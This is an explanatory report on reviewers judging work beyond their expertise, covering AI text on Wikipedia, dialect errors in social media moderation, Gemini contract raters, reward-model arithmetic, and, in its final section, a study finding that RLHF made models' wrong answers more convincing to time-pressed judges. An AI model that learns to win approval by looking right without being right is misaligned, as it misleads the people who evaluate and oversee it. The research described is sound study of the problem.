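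Quick reviews may miss many serious problems. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings students and other newcomers to Wikipedia, ran 3,078 articles from its programs through an AI detector called Pangram, which flagged 178. Its staff then compared the flagged articles with their sources, as it describes in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Only 7%, or about 12 articles, had fake sources. More than two-thirds, or at least 119, failed verification, meaning they cited real and relevant sources that did not contain the information. Most of the edits the staff removed had looked acceptable on a quick reading.

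A test for nonexistent sources would therefore have caught about a tenth as many articles as the staff did by reading the sources. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month on this checking, far more time than the articles had probably taken to write. They did not check the articles that Pangram left unflagged, so it is unclear how much more often AI text fails than students' own work. The staff also nominated some of the worst articles for deletion, but other editors canceled several of the nominations.

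Wikipedia has since made the question easier for reviewers to answer. In March 2026 its editors barred AI-generated text from new and existing articles, apart from limited uses such as suggested refinements to an editor's own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). In August they widened the speedy deletion rule to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added more technical signs, according to Czarking0 and colleagues. A reviewer no longer has to show that an AI-written article is false or that nobody checked it, only that a chatbot clearly wrote it. This means an accurate article can break the rule, while reviewers still have to check human-written articles for false claims.

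Editors can go further when a person has a history of adding AI text. Under Wikipedia's deletion guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, they may undo that person's similar edits without reviewing each one. They can also nominate articles that the person wrote alone. If nobody objects within five days, an administrator confirms that the conditions hold and deletes the articles. Anyone may restore the material after checking it against its sources. This guideline allows the removal of articles that nobody had time to check, whereas the expiry date that the Foundation proposed in 2017 would have let them stay. Removing them protects readers but also loses any accurate material.

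Wiki Education says in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that it treats a flag from Pangram, its AI detector, as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that AI wrote the text. Staff take flagged text out of live articles and ask the author to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the author can do that, the text may return. Finding the right passage in a physics paper may take a physicist, but a reviewer who knows no physics can often see whether a sentence and a passage match when they are side by side.

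## Social media moderators judging dialects they do not speak

Paid social media moderators often have to decide within seconds about whatever the software sends them, whereas a Wikipedia reviewer who knows nothing about Bahraini composers can leave an article about one for somebody else. When reviewers lack the right knowledge, Wikipedia tends to get a backlog, while a social media platform tends to leave up posts that break its rules and remove harmless ones.

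### How moderators get posts and how employers score them

Software usually screens posts first. It estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, may remove the post if the estimate is high enough, and sends uncertain cases to human moderators. Moderators may also review posts that users report.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, has studied social media moderators. For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed 14 people, six of them current or former moderators for outside contractors in North Africa. Applicants for these jobs needed moderate English and had to pass an interview. They then trained for up to a month and took tests on the platform's rules and on Arabic dialects. In *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), moderators said such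 tests were easy to pass.

The contractors score moderators on how many posts they judge, how fast and how accurately. One TikTok moderator had to review about 170 videos a day and decide on each within 20 seconds to a minute. Moderators sometimes sped up a video to finish sooner. They earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, plus up to $100 for good scores, and a mistake could reduce their pay or get them fired.

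At that pace, 170 videos take only one to three hours. Unless the moderator had other work they didn't mention, the pressure came more from the time limit on each video than from the daily total. Other moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to handle 700 to 1,000 posts a day. Over seven working hours, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per post.

Moderators' accuracy scores depend on who checks their decisions. In *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a former moderator in Kenya describes asking a quality analyst, also Kenyan, about posts in Tanzanian Kiswahili. The analyst would say to decide now and discuss it at the next training session. If the decision turned out to be wrong, the moderator lost points. When a checker doesn't know the dialect either, some wrong decisions will probably count as correct, so a company's own accuracy figures may be least reliable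 for the dialects its staff know least.

### Posts from any Arab country

Moderators for TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told Elswah that they received posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect, so a Tunisian might have to judge a post from the Gulf. Bergman and Diab (2022) say in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian.

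Words that look familiar can mislead a moderator more than unknown ones. *Zamel* is a common slur in Morocco and a type of singing in Yemen. A phrase that wishes someone good health in Syria or Lebanon means "go to hell" in Morocco. A Moroccan moderator who sees either of these in a harmless post may confidently remove it. She may also leave up a Yemeni insult she has never heard, because she can't name a rule it breaks.

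One moderator told Elswah that most mistakes came from not understanding the language. Moderators learn about some mistakes when they lose points, so they are well placed to notice a pattern, but they also have a motive to blame how the company assigns posts. With only six moderators and no measured error rate, the study can't show how common these mistakes are. Elswah also surveyed 111 users in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, and about 41% said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, but nobody checked how many of those decisions were wrong.

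A moderator can also understand a post and still apply the wrong country's rule. TikTok adapts some of its rules to local customs. At the time of the study, it allowed a woman in short sleeves in a video from Tunisia but not in one from the Gulf. Moderators said they had trouble remembering which rule applied where. Meta, YouTube and X mostly use the same rules everywhere, which are easier to learn but suit some places poorly.

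### Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

Elswah and colleagues compared the Maghrebi study with CDT's work on three other languages. In each case, moderators lacked some of the knowledge a local reader would have.

| Language | What moderators had to judge | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Posts from any Arab country | Moderators confused dialects |
| Kiswahili | Posts from across East Africa, with mostly Kenyan moderators | *Shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya |
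| Tamil | Posts that software had translated into English | Moderators did not know the original language |
| Quechua | Many varieties of Quechua, plus Spanish posts from across South America | Harmful posts stayed up because the Spanish rules had no equivalent for the terms |

Hiring Tamil speakers would not have been enough if they saw only English translations, because they couldn't have used what they knew about the original wording. Machine translation has improved since moderators described this system, but even a good translation can lose the tone of a joke or the force of a local insult.

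Moderators who knew Quechua sometimes recognized a harmful post but had no rule that let them remove it. They had little power to change the rules, even when they were the company's best experts on the language. Tamil users described a similar gap, since some American platforms did not treat caste as a protected characteristic. Sending such posts to a native speaker helps only if the rules allow that moderator to act on them.

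These mistakes can also spread, because companies train their automated filters on moderators' decisions. If moderators keep removing a harmless phrase they misread, the software may learn to remove it too.

### JamiiForums

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion platform founded in 2006, hires moderators from each of the Kiswahili-speaking countries it serves and assigns them posts from their own country, so Rwandans review posts from Rwanda. The platform uses automation only to remove spam and insults, and to take down posts that users have reported several times. A moderator then makes the final decision on those reported posts.

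Many of the people Elswah interviewed praised the results. A member of the JamiiForums team said local knowledge also helps the platform resist government requests to remove posts, because the moderators understand why an official has complained. But nobody measured the platform's accuracy, and its users may like it for other reasons, such as its willingness to refuse those requests.

Elswah calls the method costly and doubts that much larger platforms could copy it. JamiiForums has about three million users a day, while Facebook's contractors alone review about three million posts a day. But a large company has more moderators to choose from, and enough Tanzanian posts to keep a team of Tanzanians busy. Matching moderators to languages is probably hardest for languages with few posts, where a specialist would often have nothing to do. In Nairobi, it was difficult partly because contractors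 preferred to hire local staff to avoid dealing with visas.

### Do people judge their own dialect better?

*The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) tested whether familiarity with a dialect affects how people label it. The study used 1,400 Arabic sentences whose writers had stated their dialect and whether they meant to be sarcastic. Twenty-two native Arabic speakers judged the sentences, and each sentence received five judgments. Sarcasm isn't against any platform's rules, but a moderator who misses it may mistake a joke for a threat.

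The table gives the annotators' F1 scores for detecting sarcasm. F1 combines the share of sarcastic sentences they identified with the share of their "sarcastic" labels that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dialect of the sentence | Egyptian speakers (11) | Levantine speakers (6) | Gulf speaker (1) | Maghrebi speakers (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian (520 sentences) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
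| Levantine (168) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gulf (176) | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Maghrebi (54) | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that native speakers of a dialect give more trustworthy labels, but their scores support this only weakly. In each of the four dialects, at least one other group did as well as the native speakers or better. Maghrebi speakers did much better than Egyptians on Maghrebi sentences, but Levantine speakers did just as well as the Maghrebi speakers. With so few annotators, differences in individual skill could easily hide an effect of dialect or create a false one.

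Scores can be compared across a row but not down a column, because 39% of the Maghrebi sentences were sarcastic but only 6% of the Gulf ones were. Someone who called every Maghrebi sentence sarcastic would have scored 0.56, slightly more than the Egyptians scored on those sentences.

The annotators also had to name each sentence's dialect. Egyptian speakers correctly labeled 88% of the Egyptian sentences, largely because they used that label so readily. They also gave it to 55% of the other sentences. Levantine speakers recognized only 53% of the Egyptian sentences but mislabeled just 5% of the rest as Egyptian. The outsiders were therefore better at telling Egyptian from other Arabic, with a d′ (a signal detection measure of sensitivity) of about 1.7, compared with about 1.0 for the Egyptians.

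Bergman and Diab, who both worked at Meta, ran a test closer to real moderation. They sampled about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten Arab countries. Annotators living in Morocco had labeled each post as hateful or harmless, and the researchers compared those labels with the judgments of experts from that post's country.

The Morocco-based annotators were most accurate on Moroccan posts, where they matched the experts 87% of the time. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the other nine countries, so the size of the annotators' advantage on Moroccan posts is unclear. Some of it may also come from differences in how often the experts agreed with one another, since even an excellent annotator can't closely match experts who often disagree. Moroccan experts agreed 92% of the time, and Egyptian experts only 64%.

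The annotators also applied a stricter threshold to posts from every other country except Saudi Arabia. They may have missed the jokes and idioms that made a post harmless, or given fellow Moroccans the benefit of the doubt. If they were too lenient with Moroccans, assigning them Moroccan posts would be a mistake. Bergman and Diab think leniency is the less likely explanation because the annotators were also most accurate on Moroccan posts. Either way, when a moderator is harsher on unfamiliar dialects, people who write in those dialects will lose more harmless posts.

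### What it takes to route posts by dialect

Both pairs of researchers recommend having native speakers judge content in each dialect. That requires *routing*, or deciding which person, group or system judges each item. A platform needs software that recognizes a post's dialect, reliable records of which dialects each moderator understands, and enough moderators for each dialect.

Software has trouble identifying Arabic dialects, as Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater point out in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Inter-annotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*. Some sentences are valid in more than one dialect, and many users write Arabic in Latin letters or switch to French partway through. A user's location isn't a reliable guide to their dialect either. When Bergman and Diab sorted posts mainly by internet address, Saudi experts said that 74% of the Arabic posts in the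 Saudi group were not Saudi, perhaps because many people have moved to Saudi Arabia from other countries.

Moderators may misjudge how well they understand a dialect. In Abu Farha and Magdy's experiment, none of the Levantine speakers who judged Maghrebi sentences said they knew the dialect, yet they matched the native speakers at detecting sarcasm. People can also overestimate their understanding. Bergman and Diab warn that many Arabs have learned to follow Egyptian Arabic from films and television but miss its local expressions. They recommend testing moderators on each dialect and its country's culture, since standard Arabic tests mostly cover the formal language of news and law.

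Even with perfect software and records, a company needs spare staff. In an invented example, a company has 50 Arabic moderators, ten for each of five dialects, and each can judge 100 posts an hour. Each group can therefore handle 1,000 posts an hour, and normally receives 750. Then a war starts, and Levantine posts rise to 2,000 an hour. The total is now 5,000, which the moderators can just manage if they may all judge any dialect. If only Levantine speakers may judge Levantine posts, the backlog grows by 1,000 posts an hour while the other moderators are idle a quarter of the time. The company can let the posts wait, pay for extra Levantine speakers all year, or send the overflow to people who may misread it. Mistakes about threats and incitement are likely to do the most harm during a crisis.

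Bergman and Diab also recommend letting annotators skip a post outside their expertise and report that the software sent it to the wrong person. This could catch some of the software's errors, but not the posts that moderators misread without noticing. Moderators also have little reason to skip a post if skipping hurts their scores.

### Meta's reform, from 2021 to 2025

In May 2021, Meta made mistakes in moderating posts about the ongoing violence in Israel and Palestine. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an outside investigation of how the company treated Arabic and Hebrew posts. Meta hired BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to carry it out.

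BSR's report *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, September 2022) found that Meta had both removed harmless posts and left up posts that broke its rules. It found no intentional bias, but some of Meta's practices affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently from others. For example, Meta didn't do enough to send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect or region. BSR made 21 recommendations, including better routing of Arabic posts that might break Meta's rules.

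Meta at first promised only to assess whether routing Arabic posts by dialect was feasible. A year later it said it was developing a system, and after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the start of the war in Gaza, it changed how it routed Arabic posts. In September 2024, Meta (2024) reported that an internal assessment had found dialect routing would make moderation of "high severity content" more precise, but the work was still in progress. On October 30, civil society groups complained in a letter (ARTICLE 19, *Israel and Palestine*, 2024) that Meta had not done enough about BSR's recommendations.

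Meta launched the system in November 2024, more than two years after BSR's report. Meta (2025) says the system detects the dialect of a post, gives priority to the moderators most likely to understand it, and adjusts to changes in demand. The company doesn't say what happens to a post when no suitable moderator is free, and giving priority to these moderators doesn't guarantee that a native speaker will judge every post.

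The reform's reach is also unclear. Meta justified it by the benefits for high-severity posts, so everyday insults and jokes may still go to moderators who speak another dialect. The update doesn't list the dialects or give the share of posts that reach someone who speaks the right one. Meta expects more accurate decisions but gives no accuracy figures from before or after the launch. It has marked the recommendation as complete, so under its own reporting rules it won't publish further updates.

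Meta's *Human rights report* on 2025 still lists as a risk languages and dialects that are hard to moderate. One example it gives of the company's response is speech recognition software for more than 1,600 languages. This could help moderators search or translate videos in neglected languages, but a Moroccan moderator who reads an accurate transcript of a Yemeni video may still misunderstand it.

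Comparing Meta's overall error rates before and after November 2024 wouldn't show what the routing achieved, because Meta made other changes in January 2025. It loosened its rules on hateful conduct, began to rely on user reports before acting on less severe violations, and generally raised the confidence threshold for automated removals. These changes alone could have reduced wrongful removals and left more harmful posts online.

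Meta could better test the new system by repeating Bergman and Diab's comparison within it. It could give the same sample of posts to moderators picked by the system and to moderators picked at random, then compare their decisions with the verdict of several experts from the country. Counting wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each dialect could show whether the system had improved moderators' understanding or only made them more lenient.

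## Contract raters told to grade AI answers they do not understand

In December 2024, the contractors who grade answers from Google's Gemini learned that they could no longer skip questions outside their own fields.

### No more skipping

These contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. TechCrunch first reported the rule change after seeing internal guidance, and Engadget quotes the old and new wording. Under the old rule, raters skipped any task for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to grade the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

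One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing a prompt to someone better qualified. Whether it did depends on where the skipped prompts went, which neither company has explained. On Wikipedia in 2017, an article that one reviewer skipped waited for the next reviewer. If Gemini's skipped prompts were also left for the next rater, some hard questions may never have been rated.

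Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, so someone who knows no cardiology can still usefully judge an answer's layout. This is a reasonable defense if the form has separate questions for layout and accuracy. If it has only one overall score, a rater ends up scoring the whole answer on the parts she understands. Her note that she lacks expertise would help only if somebody used it to discount the score or find a second rater, and Google hasn't described what it does with these notes.

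The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that checks an answer's accuracy against material supplied with the question. The benchmark doesn't help with a medical question that comes without any.

Google added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. It gave the Guardian a similar statement in 2025, according to Futurism. So we can't assume that the Gemini ratings train a reward model. But ratings used only to measure quality can still mislead a company. If raters reward tidy paragraphs, a new version of Gemini that writes tidier paragraphs but makes the same medical errors will look like an improvement.

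### Three minutes for an answer

Short deadlines were a problem before the rule changed. In 2023, workers who graded Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. In one type of task, they received a question, Bard's answer and a few sentences from that answer, along with the sources for those sentences. Google warned in its instructions that such sentences often misrepresented the source or added to it. In three minutes, a worker may be able to compare one sentence with one short passage, but not find out whether the source is right.

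Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the US. Among those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. A union helped run the survey, and workers with complaints were probably more likely to answer it, so the true shares could be lower.

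Raters could make up for some missing knowledge by asking colleagues, but GlobalLogic made that harder. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that in early 2025 the company banned the use of its social channels during working hours, after union members used them to circulate a survey on pay and conditions. Its content moderators also could no longer ask one another too many questions, although they had to maintain 97% accuracy.

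### Hiring people with degrees

Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them, including writers and teachers with advanced degrees. But Fraizer says super raters do the same kind of work as generalists for higher pay. One of the first 25 had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, which would help him judge lesson plans but not answers about heart drugs.

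In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 people and eliminated most of its generalist "tutors", who had trained its chatbot Grok, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs as it shifts from generalist to specialist AI*. The company planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold and was hiring in fields including medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

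By 2026, specialist rating was a large business. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, bankers and programmers who can earn $150 an hour or more. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance at $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another. Nobody has published how often these specialists get questions from their own field.

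Expertise also doesn't guarantee effort. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Employers on these projects had fired several contractors for letting AI do their work, and told reviewers to watch for people who finished very quickly. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

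### From a choice to a score

Whether it makes a difference depends on the kind of error and on how the developer uses the ratings. In RLHF, most reward models turn the raters' choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is 2.2 points higher, 90%.

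During training, software adjusts the scores so that the formula gives the raters' actual choices the highest possible probability. If raters choose A in a share p of comparisons, the gap that fits best is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This calculation uses only the raters' choices, so a specialist who checked a drug interaction and a generalist who liked the writing have the same influence. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a model on the choices without a separate reward model, uses the same formula.

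### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If careful raters pick the correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, the correct answer scores 2.2 points higher. If 40% of ratings instead come from people who choose at random, the correct answer wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of comparisons, and its lead shrinks to 1.05 points. It would stay ahead even if 80% of the ratings were random.

Random errors still do some harm because they shrink the gap in reward between better and worse answers. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for straying too far from the original model, so a smaller gap changes the model less. The errors may also be concentrated in certain subjects. If raters guess about cardiology but can tell a polite answer from a rude one, training will improve the model's politeness more than its medical accuracy.

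A developer who knows how often people guess can correct for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that people choose at random 10% of the time. In the example, correcting the 74% for random choices recovers the original 90%.

Errors are harder to correct when raters rely on the same surface cue. Suppose 30% of ratings come from people who can check the facts and who pick the correct answer 90% of the time. The other 70% come from people who pick the tidier answer 85% of the time. When the correct answer is also the tidier one, it wins 86.5% of comparisons and scores 1.86 points higher than the wrong answer. When the wrong answer is tidier, as with the ibuprofen advice, the correct one wins 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 15% = 37.5% of comparisons and scores 0.51 points lower.

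If the reward model gives separate credit for correctness and tidiness, these two results determine how many points each is worth. The credits add up to 1.86 when the same answer has both qualities, and correctness minus tidiness is −0.51 when one answer is correct and the other is tidy. Correctness would therefore be worth 0.67 points and tidiness 1.18, so a model in training would gain more reward by tidying a wrong answer than by correcting it.

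An employer might try to fix both problems by collecting more ratings and going with the majority. The table shows how often the majority would pick the correct answer if raters judged independently.

| Invented example: raters per comparison | 40% choose at random | 70% favor tidiness, and the wrong answer is tidier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 38% |
| 3 | 83% | 32% |
| 5 | 89% | 28% |
| 11 | 96% | 19% |
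| 27 | over 99% | 9% |

Adding raters makes the majority more accurate when the errors are random, but less accurate when most people share the same mistake. So the contractor who chose at random was partly right about the effect of having hundreds of colleagues. Deliberate sabotage also does limited damage while it is rare. If 5% of ratings came from people who reversed a careful rater's choice, the correct answer would still lead by 1.8 points. Contractors who all consult the same chatbot may do more harm, because they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

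Whether specialists are worth their price depends on why generalists make mistakes. At $150 an hour, a specialist's 12-minute review costs $30. Fraizer gives a starting wage of $16 an hour for generalists at GlobalLogic, so a four-minute rating costs about $1.07, and $30 buys 28 of them. If the generalists' errors are random, the 28 ratings are probably the better purchase. But if most of the generalists judge answers by their tidiness, one specialist is far more likely to catch the ibuprofen error.

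Another, cheaper remedy is to show raters two answers that look equally tidy. Raters who judge by tidiness would then have to guess, and the correct answer would win 62% of comparisons. With 27 raters, the majority would be right 90% of the time. But a developer can only equalize the cues it knows about, and raters may fall back on another one, such as a confident tone.

### What raters reward

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how a confident tone affects crowd workers' ability to spot errors in AI answers. They had language models write more or less assertive answers, asked the workers to mark the errors, and compared the results with their own more careful checks. The workers missed factual errors more often when an answer was assertive. The careful checks caught these errors, so the workers were making mistakes and not just expressing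 a taste for confident prose.

Raters can also take the presence of sources as a sign of accuracy. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing two AI systems that search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. Wiki Education also found AI-written articles with citations that didn't support their claims. Raters who only count footnotes or check that the links work will miss this problem.

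Length may be the strongest cue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward based only on answer length. This produced most of the improvement they got from ordinary reward models. An AI judge compared the answers in place of human raters, so part of the result could reflect that judge's bias toward long answers.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, has tried to separate style from substance. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: the answer's length and its number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect on votes. After they adjusted for style, some small models, including GPT-4o mini, dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But some long answers win because they contain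 more useful information, and the formula treats them the same as padded ones.

A few biased ratings may be enough to teach a reward model a preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data gave a reward model a strong bias toward certain formats. A model can easily recognize a format in an answer on any subject, whereas each medical error is different.

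None of these studies compared raters working in their own field with raters working outside it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, for instance, ask their own questions and may know a lot about the subject. The experiments show that ordinary raters reward these cues, but they did not measure how much worse the problem gets when a rater understands only part of the answer.

### Specialists and crowd workers

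Machine translation offers a more direct comparison. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark every error in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine translations, and they ranked the translation systems very differently from crowd workers who had scored the same material. Some automatic measures matched the professionals' judgments better than the crowd workers' scores did. The crowd workers had given overall scores instead of marking errors, so the gap may partly reflect the method. If so, a company could reduce it by changing its rating form, which costs less than replacing its raters.

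*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found a similar initial split over fiction. People with training in creative writing strongly preferred passages by human writers to passages a chatbot wrote in response to a prompt, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the team further trained the model on a single author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages as well. Unlike a translation, a passage of fiction has no indisputable errors, so the initial split doesn't prove that the lay readers were wrong.

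Companies often check their raters by measuring how often they agree with one another. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experienced professionals compare work from their own occupations, and they agreed 71% of the time. These similar rates do not show that the contractors were as accurate as the professionals, because the tasks were too different for a fair comparison and raters can agree without being accurate. Raters who knew nothing about the subject but picked the tidier answer 85% of the time would agree on about 75% of pairs. To measure accuracy, a company needs some items whose correct answers specialists have already established.

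### When both raters may be right

In the ibuprofen case, two raters who disagree can't both be right, and a cardiologist can tell them who is wrong. A specialist can't settle that way whether a chatbot should joke about religion, or how firmly it should advise a woman whose parents object to her marriage. People who fully understand an answer and agree on the facts may still want different answers.

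Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to study such differences in judgments of safety. More than 100 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. Another 990 conversations each received 60 to 70 ratings from people in the US and India. The researchers recorded the raters' gender, age and ethnicity, and found that groups differed in what they considered unsafe, which a single majority verdict per conversation would have hidden. Differences in subject matter can't explain these results, because everyone in a given set of raters saw the same conversations.

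*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models, along with their ratings and a survey of their backgrounds and preferences. The researchers found that the choice of raters can change which model ranks highest. However, participants chose what to talk about, and some groups were more likely to raise controversial topics, so part of the difference in ratings may come from the conversations themselves. Nearly all the conversations were in English, so the dataset leaves out most of the people who would need a rater who knows another language.

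Cultural competence is partly knowledge and partly a matter of whose standards apply. A Moroccan rater who takes the Yemeni word *zamel* for a slur has made a mistake that a Yemeni can correct. But if two Yemenis who know a song disagree about whether it is offensive, a third only adds another opinion. A company can test raters' knowledge with an exam. For questions of standards, it needs raters from the communities that the answer will affect, and it must decide how much weight to give each.

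Raters also disagree for more mundane reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced most of the disagreements they examined to causes such as vague requests and differing tastes in style. If a user asks for "something short about Rome", one rater may prefer a two-line history and another a list of sights. Neither has made an error, and the user could settle the disagreement by explaining what she wants, without help from a specialist or a representative of another culture.

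The Bradley-Terry formula treats all these cases alike. Suppose that 60% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer A nine times out of ten, and the other 40% to a group that prefers B just as strongly. A wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of comparisons and leads by 0.32 points. A would also win 58% if 80% of raters chose at random and the rest, judging carefully, chose A nine times out of ten. The reward model could not distinguish a deep division between two communities from inattention by most raters, and would favor the larger group's answer.

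A developer can tell the two situations apart if it records who gave each rating and occasionally shows people the same pair twice. Someone with a firm preference will usually choose the same answer again, while someone who guesses will switch about half the time. But a rater who relies on tidy paragraphs will also be consistent, so repeated choices can't separate values from shared mistakes. To separate them, the developer could show raters the relevant facts and see whether they change their minds. A warning about bleeding should persuade most people to abandon the ibuprofen answer, but is unlikely to change their views on jokes about religion.

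Raters also can't express a preference for an answer they aren't offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If both answers about the marriage assume that an adult should decide alone, a rater who thinks the family should have a say can only pick the one she dislikes less, and the reward model will record her choice as approval.

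## Did training on hurried ratings make AI answers harder to check?

If raters approve of answers that merely look right, a model trained on their ratings may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving people a few minutes per item to judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF. They approved more of the answers given after RLHF, though hardly more were correct. A year later, three other researchers examined the code and argued that serious bugs in the training may have caused much of the effect.

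### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

One of the experiment's two tasks used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 3,800 words. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice. A judge saw the question, the passage, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right.

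APPS is a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each one, and a judge had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. Judges could write their own tests and run the program on them, but the website stopped them from copying the code into ChatGPT.

The passages went to 35 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The programs went to ten students with Python experience, most of them studying computer science or electronic engineering. The team had hired 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs, but after a practice round it dropped those who did badly, agreed blindly with the model, cheated or were careless. Judges earned more for correct decisions, $3 instead of $1.50 for a passage and up to $9 for a program. Unlike the rater with the ibuprofen answer, these judges had relevant skills but little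 time.

Three to five people without a time limit had determined the right answer to each QuALITY question. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Judges rated their confidence in each answer on a five-step scale. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. They assessed both versions of the model on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced an answer or seeing any question twice.

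### What the training rewarded

Wen and colleagues trained the QuALITY model twice, once with a task-specific reward model they built from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and once with a general one they built from votes on Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule that imitated a hurried judge. Because judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the rule rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the supplied tests. The rule matched the judges' verdicts almost as well (a correlation of 0.59) as the judges matched one another (0.63).

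None of these rewards came from the three-minute or ten-minute ratings. The people behind the task-specific verdicts had no time limit, and visitors to Chatbot Arena vote when they like, though Wen and colleagues suspect many spend only about a minute. The experiment tested how hurried judges cope with a model trained on flawed rewards, not what happens when a company trains a model on those judges' ratings.

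### More approval, hardly more correct answers

| Result, before → after RLHF | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers approved, change in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

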